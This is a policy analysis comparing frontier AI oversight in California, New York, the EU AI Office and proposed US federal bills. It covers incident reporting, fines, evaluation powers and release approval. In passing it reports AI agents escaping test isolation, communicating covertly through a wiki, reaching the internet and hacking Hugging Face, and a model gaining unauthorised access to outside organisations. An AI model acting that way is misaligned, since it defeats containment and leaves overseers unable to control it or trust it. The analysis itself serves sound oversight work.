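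Amendments in the summer moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, a cabinet-level body that oversees much of the state's administration, and placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. In August, after criticism from companies including Anthropic, lawmakers removed the division but kept the board and enlarged it to nine members. The board would have approved regulations that updated the definition of a covered model and set requirements for auditors. Incident reports would have gone to the attorney general.

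Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. So the veto was not a judgment on having a dedicated regulator, which the bill no longer included by then.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, did not revive the division or the board. A version from the summer of 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final law dropped that power. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature.

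Without that power, updating a definition takes longer. If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027, a legislator has to introduce a bill, both chambers have to pass it and the governor has to sign it. An ordinary California bill passed that year would take effect on 1 January 2028. An attorney general with the original power could have changed the threshold sooner, without a legislative majority. But one elected official could then have decided which companies the law covered, and companies near the threshold would have had good reason to try to influence the next election.

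The table compares the two states' final arrangements.

| Task | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Register large developers and charge fees | DIGIT, with DFS | No such duty |
| Receive incident reports | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| Receive summaries of risks from internal use | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| Add reporting requirements by rule | DIGIT | Nobody; the legislature must act |
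| Accept equivalent federal reporting rules | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| Recommend new definitions | DIGIT | Department of Technology |
| Sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Plan a public computing cluster | Not in the act | A consortium within the Government Operations Agency |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the limit does not rise for repeat violations. Ten violations would cost a developer at most $10 million in California, compared with $28 million in New York. The computing cluster, called CalCompute, is meant to give researchers and others cheaper access to computing power. It has little to do with oversight, and the Government Operations Agency would not ordinarily handle a safety report.

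### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year ahead of New York's act, but most of the record California should have by now is not public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, when the Department of Technology's first recommendations are also due.

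An incident in July 2026 shows how little information the law may guarantee the state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, by Lawfare contributor Keshav Narayan (2026), describes how OpenAI tested the cyber skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block dangerous activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

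It is unclear whether this was a critical safety incident under California's definition, which New York copied. Without injuries or catastrophic damage, it could qualify only under the clause on deceiving the developer, which also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Escaping from isolation certainly defeats a control, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone and whether the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. If OpenAI's lawyers had concluded that it did not qualify, the state would have had no right to a report on one of the year's most alarming failures.

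A single office would not have solved this, because the same definition would have bound it. However, DIGIT could try to use section 1429 to require reports of a broader class of events, and no California agency has an equivalent power.

StateScoop reports that in September Newsom ordered officials to speed up a new system for independent audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. The order suggests that he no longer considered reporting sufficient, but it is little evidence of whether the division of labour was at fault.

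### Starting quickly and changing later

Existing agencies can start work sooner than new ones. California had 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and the day it took effect, but it used the Office of Emergency Services, which already had premises, a budget and staff on duty at all hours to take reports of fires and floods. New York, which created a new office called DIGIT, allowed nine months after the final signing. Almost six of those months had passed when Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, leaving him 102 days to prepare.

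The comparison makes California look somewhat better than it should, because its agencies had less to set up. They needed a way to receive a few confidential reports a year, but no registration portal, ownership lists or fees. Even so, a developer with an emergency on a Sunday night might be better off calling the Office of Emergency Services than a newly staffed office in a financial regulator.

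New York should be quicker to adapt once its office is running. If the first reports have too little detail to be useful, DIGIT can propose a rule requiring more, while California's agencies have to wait for a bill. Both states need the legislature to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. California is a year ahead on those definitions, since DIGIT's first yearly report is not due until January 2028.

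### Who answers for a failure

When one office registers the companies, reads their reports and writes the rules, legislators know whom to summon after something goes wrong. California divides the responsibility among several agencies, which can make it harder to tell who should answer for a failure. If a developer published a vague safety framework, submitted brief summaries of its internal risks and then had a serious accident, each agency could have an explanation. The Office of Emergency Services might correctly say that it received what the law required, the Department of Technology that its task was to review definitions, and the attorney general that no one had referred a case.

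The usual objection to a single office is that it takes too many decisions away from elected legislators. *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation before the final amendments, criticised the bill for giving significant authority to executive agencies. The rule-making section of the final act is open to the same objection, since "safety and transparency" could justify a very long questionnaire. But that section does not give DIGIT control over what companies build or release, and a court could strike down a rule that went beyond the act's purpose. The objection would be more serious if the office gained stronger powers.

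New York also splits responsibility between officials. The governor appoints the superintendent, while voters elect the attorney general. A governor who wanted to treat a favoured company leniently could pressure DIGIT but could not order the attorney general to drop a case. California has the same safeguard, because its attorney general is also elected and the other three bodies answer to the governor.

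### Who has the expertise

None of the bodies in either state began as a research centre for frontier models. California's emergency office specialises in disasters, and its Department of Technology mainly runs and buys computer systems for the state. DIGIT's deputy director is a technology lawyer who headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That is good experience for setting up a registration system, but it helps less in judging the quality of a developer's test for bioweapon risk.

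A host department can build a specialist team, however, as DFS has done before. In testimony published by the New York State Assembly, the official who led its research and innovation division from 2022 described tripling the staff who supervise virtual currency companies, issuing eleven pieces of guidance and collecting more than $200 million in enforcement actions. The official was describing their own achievements, and cryptocurrency firms are closer to a financial regulator's usual work than AI laboratories are. Still, a single office lets new experts work in one place, whereas California would need people who understand frontier models in at least three agencies or would have to share the same few among them.

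State agencies are short of AI staff even for simpler tasks than overseeing developers. StateScoop cites a November survey by the national association of state chief information officers, in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mostly direct their own states' use of AI, but they would recruit from the same pool as an agency overseeing developers.

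New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright want to bring in outside expertise. Their bill, introduced at the end of October, would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, or companies could "run circles around them". He added that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information.

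The bill would keep responsibilities divided between DIGIT and the attorney general and strengthen the powers of both. For example, DIGIT could limit computing, and the attorney general could seek court orders. The bill would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion over three years, including a laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Such a laboratory would currently count as a frontier developer but not a large one, and would not have to register.

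### What can fall between two agencies

New York's design is less unified than it looks, because DIGIT receives the incident reports and risk summaries but the attorney general is the one who can act on most of them. DIGIT must "consider" passing them to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it does not have to pass on any.

This could matter in an ordinary case. Suppose a developer learns of a critical incident on 1 March and reports it on 20 March, far outside the 72 hours allowed. DIGIT can see that the report is late, but it cannot fine the company for that. The attorney general can sue if DIGIT refers the matter. Otherwise, ASSET may never learn of the incident, since the report is confidential. Outsiders also could not tell whether DIGIT held back for a respectable reason, such as wanting the company to keep sharing information, or because the report sat in a queue.

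The case for keeping testers apart from enforcers partly supports this discretion, but it is weaker here because the law already compels the report and a company gains nothing by being candid about a missed deadline. DIGIT and the attorney general could deal with the problem without a new law by agreeing in writing that late, missing and apparently false reports always go to ASSET, while DIGIT keeps its discretion over the rest.

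California has the same split between its Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general, and a second split between the emergency office and the Department of Technology. The department must recommend definitions, and the best evidence of whether they work is in the reports the emergency office receives, including those about models that only just met the definition. The emergency office may share reports with other state agencies but doesn't have to. If it shares none, the department will review the threshold with much the same information as the public. In New York, by contrast, the people who recommend changes will have read the reports.

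A developer operating in both California and New York will report the same incident to two offices under different deadlines, while a third state may receive no report. Narayan suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports, without new legislation, through a platform that financial regulators already use. DFS is well placed to try this because it is a financial regulator, but California's emergency office might have to join a system that wasn't built for its work. New York's act protects reports that DIGIT sends to another government from disclosure under New York's records law, but the receiving state's own law could still require disclosure.

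On balance, New York's arrangement is stronger, though the newness of the office has little to do with it. The main advantages are that the office keeps a list of the companies, it can ask for more information without a new law, and the same people read the reports and propose amendments. California could get most of this by having the Office of Emergency Services register companies, giving it the power to make rules, and requiring it to share what it learns with the Department of Technology. California would keep its head start and would not need to recreate the Frontier Model Division. New York has yet to enforce anything, and an office with broad powers and few staff could easily do worse than a narrow one that responds when contacted.

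## An office that can investigate and fine

The European Union's AI Office does most of the jobs that New York divides between DIGIT and the attorney general, and it can also test models. It advises companies on the AI Act, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and prepares the decisions by which the European Commission fines a developer or takes its model off the market. Britain is still debating whether the body that tests models should also regulate developers, as the EU's does. The power to enforce the rules against model developers began only on 2 August 2026, so the office has a four-month enforcement record.

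The AI Act covers more developers than the New York and California laws. It applies to any "general-purpose" model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, once a company puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every such company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also address risks of large-scale harm, including harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

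### Part of the Commission

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Article 88, EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. The office's staff work in DG CONNECT, the Commission's technology department, under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy.

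National authorities therefore cannot enforce the rules on the models themselves. They do supervise many AI systems, the products that companies build on models, but the 2026 digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, gave the AI Office more of that work. Under the amended Article 75, the office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems whose maker also made the model, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts, and products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

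Suppose an American developer sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, and a Spanish start-up builds a recruitment tool on the same model. The AI Office supervises the chatbot and the model, and a Spanish authority supervises the recruitment tool. If the tool ranks candidates unfairly because of a flaw in the model, the Spanish authority can act against the start-up but must ask the Commission to act against the developer. When a national authority reports a suspected breach by a system such as the chatbot, the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons for any decision not to act. Article 88 sets no deadline for responding to a request about a model.

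The AI Board, one of two other bodies that advise the office, has a representative from each member state. It gives its view before the office evaluates a model, but it cannot veto an evaluation or a fine. Since the omnibus, the Commission must also take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice covers the act's duties. The code for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply.

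The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or request measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. A third of the members (20 people) can authorise the panel to seek information about a model through the Commission. But the Commission can decline to follow up an alert or a request for information. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

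### From a request to a fine

The omnibus did not change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101, so the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and the maximum fines are the same as when the EU adopted the act in 2024.

An inquiry normally begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask a developer for the documents that the act requires developers to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making the request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants and a deadline.

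If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it, up to the full access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for access, and a developer that knew exactly which questions they asked could train its next model to answer them well.

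The Commission can hire independent experts to do the testing. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. In judging experts' independence, the Commission considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. This check could exclude many of the best-qualified people, since working for the companies that make frontier models is the obvious way to learn how to test them.

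The third power is to request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can ask a developer to do:

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

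The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request, so these requests are effectively orders. The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties specific to the most advanced models, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can order the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but it can fine a breach of Article 55 without an evaluation. During a structured dialogue, a developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

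A developer can fairly easily restrict or withdraw a model that customers reach over the internet, because it can switch off access from Europe. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop offering them but cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded. Recalling such a model would probably achieve little beyond discouraging respectable companies from using it.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it has provisional grounds for finding an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. A developer would probably challenge such an order, because interim measures do not appear in Articles 91 to 93. The Commission introduced them in a regulation meant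 to settle the details of evaluations and proceedings for fines.

### How large a fine can be

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the four grounds for a fine. The Commission must find that the developer, intentionally or through negligence, broke the act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. If T is the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine is the larger of

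0.03 × T and €15 million.

For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is 3%, or €300 million. The fixed sum of €15 million is the ceiling only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. One with a turnover of €40 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover. The act caps fines on smaller companies at the lower of the two figures when the breach concerns an AI system, but Article 101 has no such rule for models. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate.

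Article 99 sets a different scale of fines for breaches that concern AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* presents it alongside the scale for models. The table shows the fines under both scales for the developer with €10 billion in turnover.

| Breach | Ceiling, whichever is higher | Maximum for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| System: prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €700 million |
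| System: most other duties | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| System: false or incomplete information | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million |
| Model: any of the four grounds | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |

The fine for a misleading answer about a model can therefore be three times the fine for a misleading answer about a system. The higher fine makes sense for an office that depends on developers to explain what their models can do.

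In other respects the Commission has stronger powers over systems. The omnibus lets the AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms, but only when it is supervising a system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate over a system. For the developer in the example, the most it could impose would be about €1.37 million a day, which would reach €300 million, the maximum for a single fine, after 219 days. The act sets no daily penalty for models, so a developer that had decided to accept one fine might keep refusing access to its model, though the Commission could also restrict sales.

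These fines are a much stronger deterrent than New York's penalties. If the same developer stood to gain €20 million by hiding an incident, it could expect to profit only if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was below one in fifteen. Smaller fines would deter it less, and nobody yet knows how the Commission will set them.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

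### The first four months

The rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office, so the account is first-hand but not disinterested.

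The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not been talking to the office informally. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about Article 55.

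Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus's rules on AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request, but anything it does send must be accurate. Article 101 contains no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

The office then faced a series of incidents involving AI agents. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. On 11 September he told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

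In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One case concerns the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July, and the other an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), who had not verified the Euronews report, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said publicly that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies.

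If the report is right, the case gives some support to the argument that companies are more candid with an office that cannot punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a body with the power to fine them less than it wanted. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cannot fine them, and it was testing both companies' leading models by 10 September. Anthropic had also offered it access to an earlier model. But the difference may instead reflect the subject, since a company has more to hide about an accident than about a product it is proud of.

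As far as public reports show, by early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any model developer, ordered a measure under Article 93 or imposed a fine.

### Whether the act covers an escaped test model

The two investigations may fail because the incidents could fall outside the act's scope. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the OpenAI agents were copies of an unreleased model. Lawyers told reporters that the office therefore has no authority over the incidents. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", however, and the agents acted in the real world when they broke into another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that it had set up a closed test, and that an accident does not turn a closed test into a real-world one.

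Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The mention of development would make little sense if everything a company did before release were exempt. But this argument may help only with models that later reach the market, and no court has ruled on the question.

Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face incident happened in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine developers for neglecting them. OpenAI would surely argue that the Commission cannot impose a penalty retroactively. The Commission could avoid that dispute by basing a fine on what happened after 2 August, such as a failure that the company had still not corrected or an incomplete answer to a request. The first fine could well be for an inadequate answer about an escape rather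 than for the escape itself.

### Pressure from trade and industrial policy

An office inside the Commission is part of an institution with other interests in AI companies. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States and is trying to persuade European businesses to adopt AI. The act's purposes include a high level of protection and support for innovation. An official who recommended withdrawing a popular American model during a tariff dispute would create a problem for colleagues elsewhere in the Commission, and perhaps for the commissioner.

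Defenders of the arrangement can point to competition law, which the Commission has enforced from the same position for decades. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion despite the risk of American retaliation. A developer fined for political reasons can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision. Leaving enforcement to member states might also make the problem worse. A developer could settle in the country with the most lenient regulator, and a government with one promising AI company of its own would be under more pressure to protect it than the Commission is.

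These replies deal better with unfair fines than with cases that never begin. Almost all of the Commission's powers over models are ones it "may" use, so a court would have very little to review if the Commission decided to wait until the trade talks were over. The panel can alert the Commission, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through a channel the office has opened, but neither can make the Commission act. Extending the four-month rule to requests about models would at least require the Commission to explain its inaction to a national authority. The objection is therefore sound on this point, although nothing public suggests that trade policy has influenced how the office handles OpenAI or Anthropic.

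### Keeping up with new models

Another objection is that the office will always be investigating a model that has already been replaced. Suppose a developer takes four weeks to answer a request, the evaluation takes eight, the developer has the minimum three weeks to reply to the preliminary findings, and the Commission needs four more to write its decision. That is 19 weeks without extensions, and a real case would probably take longer. Anthropic had a successor to April's Mythos by June, in less time than that. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work.

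However, the office does not have to start from scratch with each release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which gives the office some warning. Many of the duties also concern company practices that carry over from one model to the next, such as how a company contains its agents and secures its weights. A finding in December that OpenAI's test environment was insecure in July would still be useful if the company tests its new models in much the same way.

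A slow investigation is much less useful when the danger comes from one particular release. If a new model can help someone make a pathogen, a decision 19 weeks later may come after the harm, and it cannot undo the release if the weights are public. Interim measures exist for such cases, but the office would need evidence within days, so it would need testers ready before the model comes out. The omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". It therefore guarantees no particular sum, and the office still has to compete with other EU spending for money.

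## Who may block a model, the nation or the state

Most of the European Commission's powers over a model begin after a company has put it on the market. Under release approval, a developer may not release a model, or in stricter versions train it further, until a public body agrees. No statute gives an American office that power. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give the federal government either release approval or a weaker power to block particular models. The debate over them has merged with an older debate about whether federal law should displace state rules.

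### Approval, and powers that look like it

Release approval differs from other oversight powers because it keeps a model off the market if the office does nothing. A developer that has filed its statement with DIGIT and paid its fee can release a model without waiting for the office to act. CAISI's tests are voluntary, so they can overrun without delaying a release. A recall power leaves the model on sale until officials use it.

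A power to block a model's release is weaker than a power to require approval first. To block a release, the government has to notice the model, reach a decision and usually justify it, and the developer may go ahead in the meantime. If officials are slow, the developer has to wait under an approval requirement, whereas the public bears the risk under a power to block. News reports tend to call both powers "blocking".

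Some bills would only prepare for a later order to block a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Like a recall in the EU, such a switch would not affect copies that others run from published weights.

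Proposals for stricter control go back several years. According to CSIS, OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models around the time of the first safety summit. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that released a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day (according to the security company ObjectSecurity), a thousand times DIGIT's daily penalty.

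### What an approving office would need

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and plans to release it on 1 June. The office first needs a rule, based on computing or ability, for deciding whether the model requires approval. The rule also has to define release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of them were copies of an unreleased model, so an office that reviewed only public launches would have had no authority over that model.

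Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), publishing a model's weights, allowing customers to fine-tune it or adding a feature may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An office that had to approve every such change would have changes to review in most weeks of the year.

Next comes the test. The same bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The bill uses this definition for outside assessments of developers, but an approving office could borrow it. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, the model passes when

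B > p × H.

If the model would bring $4 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.4%. If the office puts the probability at 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. At 0.5%, the harm is $5 billion and it fails. It is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish those two probabilities for an event that has never happened, so the office would probably rely on something it can measure instead.

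One measurable rule would be that the model's safeguards must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get help with a pathogen. The office's testers make 1,000 attempts, and none succeeds. This sounds conclusive, but if the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

It takes about 3,000 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%, and only if the testers are as inventive as the attackers. With only 1,000 clean attempts, the decision therefore depends on which side must prove its case. If the developer must show that the model meets the limit, 1,000 attempts are too few and the office refuses approval. If the government must show that the model exceeds the limit, the same test results give it no evidence and the model goes on sale.

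The office also needs a deadline. Suppose the law allows 30 days, and on the 28th day the testers ask for three more weeks. For a model that would earn $10 million a day, the extension would cost the developer $210 million. If the deadline expires instead, a short-staffed office will approve models it has not examined where the law treats expiry as consent, and keep safe models off the market where the law treats it as refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed gate run by CAISI would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

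The developer needs a way to appeal a refusal. A judge can't rerun the tests and would mostly ask whether the office followed its procedure and had reasonable grounds. If the case took six months, the developer might have already replaced the model by the time it won. So the most important hearing would probably be the first, where the judge decides whether the refusal stands during the case.

### The three bills

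*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison published on 4 December, describes the same basic structure in all three proposals. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the proposals is law, and any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

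The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. On 23 July they introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November without Obernolte's formal support.

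The July text gives the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another blog post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates this position. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main regulations, including those for licensing independent verification organisations. These outside bodies would assess the safety practices of "very large" developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would be exempt.

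The verifiers would have a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. However, the under secretary may raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to get dangerous abilities from less computing, as Ansari expects, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the computing threshold.

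The July bill would let the commerce secretary block a model by emergency order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the secretary bears the burden of proof for these orders. A developer gets a hearing and court review, and penalties run to $10 million a day. The trigger is presumably an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. But a catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material *risk*. A model that might help build a weapon in two years arguably poses a present risk today, so "imminent" may restrain the secretary less than it appears to.

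Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, in which a developer must get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It is the only proposal with formal support from both parties, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

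| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced in July, revised in November | Introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Regulator in Commerce | Under Secretary for AI Security (July text) | New regulator | New regulator, with CAISI setting requirements |
| Power to block | Emergency orders (July text) | No release without approval | Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
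| Evaluators | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval conditions | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive under the November revision | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power over a company's internal work. Government evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before release, a requirement that would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. CAISI could also make companies obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

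Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once. Until the rest took effect, the secretary could halt a model but would have few of the evaluators and standards that should inform the decision. Over those 18 months, the length of cyber task that models can manage would grow about twelvefold (2^3.6) if it kept doubling every five months, the rate AISI found.

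A practical argument for government evaluators is that there are very few companies to evaluate. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Licensed verifiers make more sense if the number of developers grows or the government can't hire enough people.

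### What the developers want

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in the autumn. Politico obtained it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government apparently could not block a model for giving expert help with a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon.

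The draft would also have displaced some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. A bill that grants a power to block can have this effect because a statute that allows blocking "only if" certain conditions hold may prevent the government from relying on older and vaguer powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

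In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a laboratory produced such a model every 120 days, each one could work on its successor for only 30 to 60 days.

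Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Here the suspicion is that leading companies want rules that they can afford to follow and new competitors cannot. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and a waiting period that binds everyone would tend to preserve companies' current ranking.

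The charge is weaker against a power to block training, which hurts the leading companies most because they train the models that officials would worry about. It is also weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds are high enough that start-ups would be exempt from its heaviest duties. The charge fits Anthropic's October draft better, because the draft combined a narrow power to block with relief from state laws. A company's support for a rule is a good reason to read the exemptions closely, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

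### A restriction without a regulator

The federal government has already restricted frontier models without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export law mainly governs who receives a technology and where. It can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an order can apply to a company's foreign staff and customers in the country.

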